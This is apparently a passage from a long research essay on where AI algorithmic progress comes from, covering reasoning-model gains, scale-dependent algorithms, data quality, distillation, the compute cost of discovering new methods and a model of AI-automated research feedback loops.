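In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain. They fitted a curve relating test scores to pre-training compute for GPT models that don't reason at length. They then used the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match o1's score, and divided that by the amount used for GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's starting point. The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

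That would make reasoning training one of the largest algorithmic improvements on record, plausibly larger than the transformer on the tests used. However, the estimate relies on few models and on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built on. For instance, if OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, comparing it with GPT-4o would credit reasoning training with improvements that were already in GPT-4.1.

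Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts that this kind of training is important but doesn't think efficiency is a good measure of it. Ho and Berg partly concede the point, noting that there may not be enough text for the enormous pre-training run that a very large gain implies. If ordinary pre-training could never reach a reasoning model's score, the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value, because the new algorithm would have done something that extra compute alone could not.

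The gains are uneven across subjects. About 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Models improved greatly at competition mathematics but hardly at all at writing fiction or identifying where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though its data included only about a year from before reasoning models appeared.

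### Computing power outside the training run

A reasoning model also uses more computing power every time it answers. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of this extra compute from the effect of training by comparing two Claude models. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and tested it with its long reasoning switched on and off. They found that training and extra run-time compute contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3, since 3 × 3 ≈ 10.

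Even that half of the gain used some extra run-time compute. With long reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Switching long reasoning on increased the output by another 10 to 20 times. A company that trains a model once and answers billions of questions with it may therefore need more hardware in total, even if the training run was smaller.

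These costs can fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that much of the progress on difficult tests depended on models that cost more to run, but that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies caused part of that fall, so better algorithms don't account for all of it.

Reinforcement learning is also no longer a minor part of training. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, according to *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood guesses that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much GPU time as GPT-4's entire pre-training. So the improvement from o1 to o3 came partly from more training compute, even if pre-training hardly grew.

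Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, the first tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. The second makes post-training equal to pre-training and nearly doubles the total, and the third multiplies the total by 5.5. Early reasoning models had the advantage of improving a part of training that still used little compute.

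Developers also use a lot of computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only around 10% of that spending went on final training runs for released models. Projections put the 2025 total at about $9 billion. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI was using considerably more computing power to work out how to train it.

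Training on a larger model's outputs can also hide compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses its answers to train a small one with 10²⁴. The small model may look a hundred times more efficient, although it could not have existed without the larger run. Epoch AI points out that this method reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer reach new ones without increasing the size of its largest run. The method could explain part of gpt-oss-20b's performance, but it is less likely to explain a model that sets a new record.

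### The leading models of 2026

As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published an estimate of training compute for any of the year's leading closed models (those whose parameters are private). In July, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power each big developer uses for research, training and running models, but the estimates aren't broken down by model. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders still can't check the prediction.

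The November and early December items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* include spending by company but still no estimate of training compute for a closed 2026 model. Spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so neither company had a fixed supply of hardware.

Capabilities have continued to improve. Epoch AI finds that after reasoning models appeared, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. By late November 2026, GPT-5 had dropped to 71st place and the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the index earlier that month, so the newest scores may not be exactly comparable with those in the table.

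Open models allow a rough estimate of training compute. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. Even pre-training it on 100 trillion tokens, a deliberately high assumption, would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. It scored 145 on the ECI, 19 points above GPT-4. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and any help from Alibaba's larger models, but it shows that a small model can now beat the best model of early 2023 with far less pre-training compute.

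### What the cases mean for the two claims

The main-driver claim gets considerable support from the period between 2023 and 2025. Most leading models of those years, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. But o3 scored 21 points more than GPT-4, and a rough calculation shows that the extra compute explains little of that gain. With ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 scored 11 points more, some of which must have come from better methods. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a threefold increase is worth at most about 5 points, which leaves at least 15 of o3's 21 points to explain in some other way.

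In a May 2025 essay, Redwood Research similarly argued that a new model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods wouldn't be much worse than o3. If that is right, better methods and data did more than larger training runs to improve leading models over those two years. This doesn't show that they did more than hardware overall, because some of o3's 15 points came from longer reasoning at run time, and OpenAI found its methods with a rapidly growing budget for experiments.

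The fixed-compute claim is harder to assess. It allows unlimited experiments and run-time compute, so heavy use of either would not refute it. But the claim is about reaching general AI, and these comparisons show only that developers could reach certain test scores with less training compute. Even the models with the highest ECI scores in November 2026 fell short in ordinary work. Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

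A closer test would set a fixed limit on the compute one team could use for each training run, including reinforcement learning, and bar the team from using the outputs of models trained with more compute. If its models kept improving for several years on work that computers can't easily check, the claim that better algorithms could bring general AI soon without more computing power would look much stronger. Recent progress isn't such a test, because developers got part of their gains by expanding reinforcement learning while it was still a tiny share of total training compute. Under a fixed limit, they could do that only until reinforcement learning took up all the remaining compute.

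## Do the gains come from new ideas, better data or larger scale?

The compute needed to reach a given score keeps falling, and researchers disagree about why. The gains may come from better training methods or better data. They may also come from running years-old methods on larger and larger machines, where those methods have a bigger advantage over earlier ones. Gains of this last kind would end if training runs stopped growing, so anyone who argues that general AI could arrive soon without more compute needs to know how much of the past improvement depended on scale.

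### Undoing the improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred from published models. They took a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error in predicting text.

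Most parts made little difference. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. Using AdamW, the standard rule for adjusting parameters, instead of a simpler rule gave a gain of 1.67. A newer way of marking each word's position in the text gave 1.44, and a newer version of the simple formula each unit applies to its input gave 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments made a difference of less than 5%.

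Gundlach and colleagues then compared the whole transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. Multiplying the separate gains, they predicted that the transformer would need 21.7 times less compute. When they trained both networks, the transformer needed 7.9 times less. The combined effect was also smaller than predicted when they reversed four of the later changes to the transformer together. They expected the compute needed to rise by a factor of 3.55, but it rose by a factor of 1.33.

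They suggest that the parts of a network work best together. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so someone who swapped only the engines would overstate how much engines had improved. For the same reason, a forecaster who multiplies together the published gains of many inventions will overestimate the total.

For gains they couldn't easily test, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other research: about 2-fold from mixtures of experts, 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

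### A lead that grows with size

Much of the missing improvement appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted the results with the formula

error = 1.9 + A/Cᵃ,

where C is training compute and A is a constant. The 1.9 is error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a measures how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

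That small difference in exponents has large effects. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get the error down to 5.3, and 29 times as much to get it down to 4.4. The two exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute more than doubles that ratio. By contrast, the transformer with four parts reversed had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those four changes reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any size.

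A second improvement, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, also depends on scale. Under the rule Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each. The older rule wastes little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this loss from the Chinchilla formula, without training any models, and they don't know how many developers had followed the older rule.

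They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the better division between parameters and data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The unrounded factors multiply to 3,360. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times larger, a difference that better data or untested inventions might explain.

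The share that depends on scale could be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixtures of experts as a twofold gain at every size, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a formula in which the advantage of mixtures of experts over ordinary transformers grows with the compute budget. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, that formula gives a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and another study found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰.

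Forethought, a research organisation, also calculated what a developer would have gained without scaling up, using totals from an earlier version of Gundlach's results. Between 2017 and 2025, better methods would have cut the compute needed for a given result 21,400-fold for a developer whose training runs grew at the historical rate, but only 155-fold for one whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed would have halved every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Almost all of the progress in the second case came from one change, the switch to transformers, without which the halving time would be far longer.

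### The measured rate depends on the starting point

If a developer trained the same modern transformer with a mixture of experts every year, using more compute each time, its measured progress would depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year if compute grew at the historical rate, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of 2. Both measurements are correct, but after five years the comparison with the LSTM would show more than elevenfold progress (1.63⁵ ≈ 11.5) without any new invention.

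In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes concludes that Epoch AI's estimate of a halving every eight months is mostly an effect of this kind. One reader objected that the estimate used many models of different sizes from each period, so the statistical fit should have found no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with equal compute. But the reader added that compute and release date rise together so closely in the data that the fit can't separate their effects well.

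The later estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues has a related weakness, because they assumed that better methods help training runs of every size equally. If better methods also make extra compute more useful, the compute saved varies with the size of the run, so no single yearly factor can describe it.

The fixed-compute claim could still be true, because a new method with a better exponent would have a large effect on a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as soon as someone used it. But past rates of progress are a poor guide to what would happen if runs stopped growing, because part of the measured progress came from their growth.

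### How much can tiny models tell us?

Gundlach's LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. Small inaccuracies in the exponents matter a great deal over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let that error vary too, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this second range exaggerates the uncertainty because it includes curves that don't match the experiments. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

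The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years finding good training settings for transformers of every size, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on settings for LSTMs. Better settings might have given the LSTM a higher exponent. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and wants someone to repeat the work with much more compute. He still thinks it lends considerable support to the idea that scale explains part of the measured progress.

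Progress on small models may also have been faster than Gundlach's tests suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the improvement can't be a delayed benefit of abandoning LSTMs. However, training time also falls when engineers keep the chips busier, which doesn't change the number of FLOP.

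Forethought found no study that measures how the gains from reinforcement learning change with compute. It expects them to depend strongly on scale, because small models succeed too rarely to learn much and stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

### The case for data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text and measured how well the models predicted that text. Their experiments therefore couldn't detect gains from better data, which may account for most of the recent progress.

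In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that forecasters wrongly credit algorithms with every improvement that extra compute can't explain. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has nearly the same design and training method as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from many computer-generated mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, chosen to resemble the work people want models to do.

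He compares this to coaching a child for an exam. The coached child does much better than an equally bright one who has never seen that kind of question, but may know less about everything else. He expects Llama 2 to beat Qwen3 on obscure internet forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that.

Millidge also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of about $1 billion a year, and he believes most of that came from large AI developers. The developers buy examples written by experts and imitation websites on which models can practise. The need for all this made him expect general AI later, because it suggests that current models lack a person's core ability to learn.

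The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 is suggestive, but Qwen3 was trained on more data as well as better data, so it also used more compute per parameter. Models trained on different datasets with the same amount of compute provide better evidence. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites three such runs by Nvidia, each with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The average score on ten tests was 53.2 with one popular dataset, 57.0 with another and 60.1 with Nvidia's own. This 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the change in network design that the paper tested.

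The paper also suggests that better data can help by stating the same facts in varied ways. A model that had seen a fact 100 times in the same words often couldn't answer questions about it, but a model trained on varied rewordings could use the fact. A developer can therefore teach a model more from the same information by having another model rewrite the text, without changing the network.

### Crossing old models with new data

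Millidge proposed training an old and a new model design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the improvement comes from. In September 2026 two researchers published a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (a network design with its training settings) and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contained web pages recommended by Reddit users. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contained pages that a trained filter had picked as the most useful from a far larger web crawl.

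One study trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute. Switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Per year, better data was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.51, and better models by about 1.24.

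Using the newest recipe and the newest data together gave only a 1.57-fold improvement a year, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicts 1.87-fold. Over six years, that is a 15-fold improvement instead of a 44-fold one. So the gains seem to overlap, much as Gundlach's did. However, when the researchers trained all 49 combinations of model and data at a smaller budget, the separate effects of model and data explained 88% of the variation in scores.

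The researchers warn that model design probably matters more in large runs than these figures suggest. Many inventions since 2019 save little compute in a small run but keep a large one from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Without them, a developer couldn't use the extra compute. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which the researchers credit with much of the progress of the previous two years.

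Data quality may matter less in large runs, because a large model can absorb almost everything, while a small one has little capacity to spare for useless text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that a developer with enough compute does best with no filtering. Nvidia's results show that the choice of dataset can still matter at 5,000 times the compute of the crossed experiment, but the largest runs of 2025 used 10,000 times as much compute as Nvidia's.

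The choice of tests affects the result too. The Pile, a 2020 dataset, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because it included patents, medical papers and computer code of little use for these multiple-choice questions. A programming test might have reversed that order. The researchers only partly tuned the training settings, and they think the true uncertainty in the gains from models is larger than their error bars.

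If data is the main source of progress, that supports the case for progress without more computing power in one way, because a better dataset needn't make the training run larger. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. After that, they would have to write or generate new text, and the experiment didn't test either.

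### Do companies buy better data or invent it?

One AI researcher doubts that spending on data drives progress. He points out that companies spend much more on their own researchers, and on computing power for experiments, than on data from human experts. He guesses that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company held its spending on expert-written data at about $100 million a year. Models have also become good at mathematics and computer security, although Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many specialists in either field to write examples.

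This objection applies only to data that companies buy. The same researcher counts building a well-filtered dataset as research, because someone had to invent and test the filter and may have read very few of the documents. He also expects AI systems to become especially good at generating data and practice tasks. So he could accept the crossed experiment's results and still argue that most of the gain came from ideas rather than from payments to experts.

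The boundary between data and algorithms is partly a matter of definition. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from new data, all of which it produced by playing against itself. As one of Byrnes's readers noted, most people would call that an algorithmic advance. Reinforcement learning for language models is harder to classify, because it needs both a training method and a supply of problems, and neither is much use alone.

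Whether gains from better data count as progress without more computing power depends largely on how much computing power it took to make the data. Filtering a web crawl takes little computing power compared with training a leading model, but generating trillions of words with a large model takes a significant amount.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, developers train a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In the original form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", ordinary training rewards only "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities might also show that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not, so the student gets more information from each example. Developers can also train the student on text the teacher has generated.

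DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of BERT's training compute. The 3% covers only DistilBERT's own training. Because DistilBERT learned from BERT, BERT had to be trained first, and training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the price of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold each year. A reader replied that distillation should have been a one-time gain, because once every company distils its small models, they can improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that improvement in the large models is enough to keep lowering the price. If a company distils its best model into one with 100 billion parameters, and the next year distils a better model into an equally good one with only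 40 billion, running a model of that quality costs less than half as much.

That process would slow down under a fixed limit on training runs unless developers found other ways to improve the teacher models. But distillation probably doesn't explain all the fast estimates of progress, because some of those studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very high rates. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote, though training compute hadn't grown much. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

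### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes divides the improvement in language models into five categories and argues that no single growth rate fits them all. He says he isn't an expert on training such models, and he revised his estimates after readers criticised them.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixtures of experts, better rules for adjusting parameters | Probably less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself |
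| Longer contexts | Forms of attention that need less memory | Very important, but hard to measure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Less precise arithmetic, better division of work between chips | Perhaps twentyfold from a careless start, with a firm ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, filtering, distillation | Large, but he gives no overall figure |
| New abilities | Reasoning at length, handling images, using tools | Efficiency is the wrong measure |

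His tenfold estimate implies a gain of about 30% a year in the core algorithm. He had originally suggested a factor of three to five. A reader then listed more than a dozen techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. One was Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters, which the reader thought was worth a factor of two by itself. One of Gundlach's co-authors pointed out that their study covered only inventions up to 2023.

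Hardware optimisation has a ceiling because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip or store a number in less than one bit. Its gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company's training program uses 60% of its chips' capacity. The company buys more chips, which spend longer waiting for data from each other, and utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. An analyst who counts this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the full increase in chips will get too high a total. Published figures suggest that much of this work only keeps pace with growing clusters. Utilisation was 30% for a 2019 system on a single chip and about 40% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips.

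Byrnes tested his categories on nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600.

He chose these factors to fit a known total rather than measuring them. But his guess of a fivefold gain in the learning algorithm over seven years is about 1.26 times a year, close to the 1.24 measured in the crossed experiment several months later. His figure for data, 1.35 times a year, is lower than the measured 1.51, but in both cases the gain from data is larger than the gain from the learning algorithm. Without the cheaper hardware, the total saving over the seven years is 100-fold, or about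 1.9 times a year.

### Five more years at fixed compute

These disagreements matter a lot once the gains compound. Suppose training runs stay the size of Grok 4's for five years while methods and data keep improving. The table shows the total gain at four rates of improvement, and how many years training runs would have to grow, at the recent rate of 3.6 times a year, to have the same effect.

| Gain per year | Basis for the rate | Gain over five years | Equivalent growth in training runs |
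|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | Crossed experiment, models only | 3 | Less than 1 year |
| 1.57 | Crossed experiment, models and data | 10 | Less than 2 years |
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 243 | About 4 years |
| 10 | Anson Ho's best guess | 100,000 | About 9 years |

If algorithms become 1.24 times as efficient each year, general AI could arrive within five years without more computing power only if today's largest training runs are already almost big enough, or if someone makes a discovery far outside the trend. Even Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP, one of the lower estimates of what general AI requires, is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Closing that gap would take about 14 years at this rate, or six and a half at 1.57 times a year. At the faster rate, better algorithms might be enough, but it would be hard to call that "soon".

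If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the same gap would close in under three years, and developers could make up for a more than 200-fold shortfall in compute within five years. If it grew tenfold each year, then after five years a training run the size of Grok 4's would be as effective as a run of 5 × 10³¹ FLOP using today's methods. The claim that better algorithms could bring general AI soon without more computing power would then be wrong only if general AI needed an enormous amount of computation, or something that greater efficiency doesn't provide.

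The two lower rates probably understate progress in leading models, because the crossed experiment left out reinforcement learning, newly written data and everything that helps only in large runs. The two higher rates probably overstate the progress possible with fixed compute, since they partly reflect growing training runs. Nanochat's 1.9 and Cunningham's 2.5 fall between them. A rate of 2 a year would give a 32-fold gain in five years, enough to close Cotra's gap but not a gap of thousands of times.

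Progress has also been uneven, which an average rate doesn't show. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from LSTMs to transformers already gave about a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels, while the later changes they tested added little. Anyone who expects a new learning algorithm to produce general AI on today's machines is counting on another leap of that kind, and the yearly rates give almost no information about when one might come.

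## Can the missing algorithms be found without more computing power?

Finding a new algorithm can take much more or much less computing power than using it. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that the researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the experiments in their paper, which they ran on one machine with eight GPUs. Grok 4's training run used about 12 million times as much compute. The human brain runs on 20 watts, but the evolutionary search that produced it may have involved far more computation than any training run.

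The fixed-compute claim limits only the size of a training run, not the number of experiments. But if researchers needed more and more hardware for experiments to find the right algorithm, general AI would still depend on more computing power, no matter how small the final training run was.

### What past discoveries cost

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each improvement, he read the original paper and added up the compute used to train every model in it. He also worked out how fast the researchers' hardware was where the paper gave enough detail. The table gives five examples.

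| Improvement | What it does | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Provides the network's basic design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in the network within a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Makes attention faster and less demanding of memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
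| ZeRO | Divides the training of a model among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

ZeRO is one of nine improvements whose experiments used negligible compute. Some methods do the same mathematics as before, only more efficiently. Researchers can test such a method without training a whole model, because the result would be identical, but they may need many chips at once.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 improvements researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. They could have developed about half under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100 GPUs. He concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. DeepSeek's record fits this conclusion, since the company developed 5 of the 17 improvements he lists for DeepSeek-V3 despite its restricted access to chips. That count may be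 too high, though, because companies tend to cite their own work.

Discovering these algorithms took more compute than these figures suggest. Published papers usually leave out failed experiments, and a later team may use far more compute to check that a method still works in a large model. The catalogue also omits whatever closed laboratories keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of hardware have little reason to use it sparingly. If their hardware had been limited, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner, or let their chips run for longer.

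Counting improvements also gives them all equal weight, and Barnett suggests that later studies compare the computing power used for each discovery with its compute-equivalent gain. The transformer, by far the largest gain in Gundlach's experiments, could easily have been developed within either limit, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to find the next large improvement on modest hardware.

Discovering better algorithms is taking more compute, however. Among improvements that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (range 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the whole increase. If the trend continues, a typical improvement of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop in 2028, and by about 2035 it will take as much as training Grok 4 did. But the trend shows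 how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed.

### Why small experiments can miss a large gain

One good reason to run bigger experiments is that an improvement that depends on scale may do little in a small model. Suppose a new method's compute-equivalent gain is 1.2 in a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that researchers know the best training settings for the old method but not for the new one, and that poor settings halve the gain.

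| Compute per run (FLOP) | Gain with good settings | Gain with poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁰ | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 10²² | 19 | 9.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 77 | 38 |

At 10¹⁸ FLOP the new method looks worse than the old one, and a sensible researcher would drop it. At 10²⁰ it is clearly better. But a researcher with a total of 10²¹ FLOP can test 1,000 ideas at the smaller size and only ten at the larger one. The researcher would probably test the best idea and reject it if using small runs, or never test it if using large ones.

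In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought suggests that larger experiments reduce the need for research taste, the skill of guessing which ideas are worth pursuing. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a very poor version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good version. Almost anyone who tried it at today's scale would notice the improvement. By the same reasoning, some algorithms that would stand out in a run of 10³² FLOP may be very hard to notice now.

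Researchers can train models of several sizes, rather than rely on a single small run, and see whether the gap between two methods widens, as Gundlach and colleagues did with transformers and LSTMs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). Extrapolating from smaller models works when performance improves smoothly with size, but it fails for methods that have almost no effect below a certain size. Reinforcement learning for language models may be one such method.

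Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show how fixed training runs could make better algorithms useless:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again, from 100 to 1,000, adds nothing, because the run is too small to benefit.

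They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept building larger data centres. If hardware stayed limited, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that get more out of a small run, as some university groups already do. We can't infer from past progress how many such algorithms exist, because the best-funded researchers have had little incentive to search for them.

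### A feedback loop on fixed hardware

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over the search for better algorithms. If AI could do all AI research, a developer could have as many researchers as its chips could run. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the hardware needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it once training ended. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which could then find further improvements. Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps speeding up this way without more hardware.

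Copies of an AI system may do less work than the same number of human experts, especially at first. If an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

Each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last. The returns parameter, r, shows whether the growing workforce can make up for this. It is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking.

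Eth and Davidson explain the idea with the example of a developer that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows.

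Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The two researchers finish the second in a month and a half, and the four researchers finish the third in just over a month. Progress accelerates even though each doubling takes more work than the one before. If this pattern continued, the software would improve without limit within eight months, which is impossible in practice but shows how quickly the time per doubling shrinks.

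In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers share the work. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

The table shows how many days each doubling takes if the first takes a month.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
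| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Progress fades when r is below 1 and accelerates when r is above 1. Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, so a loop that fades could still produce large gains if it started fast. And r can't stay above 1 forever, because it must fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware.

Nobody can yet observe r for AI systems that do research, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For image recognition, an Epoch AI analysis gave a central estimate of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem.

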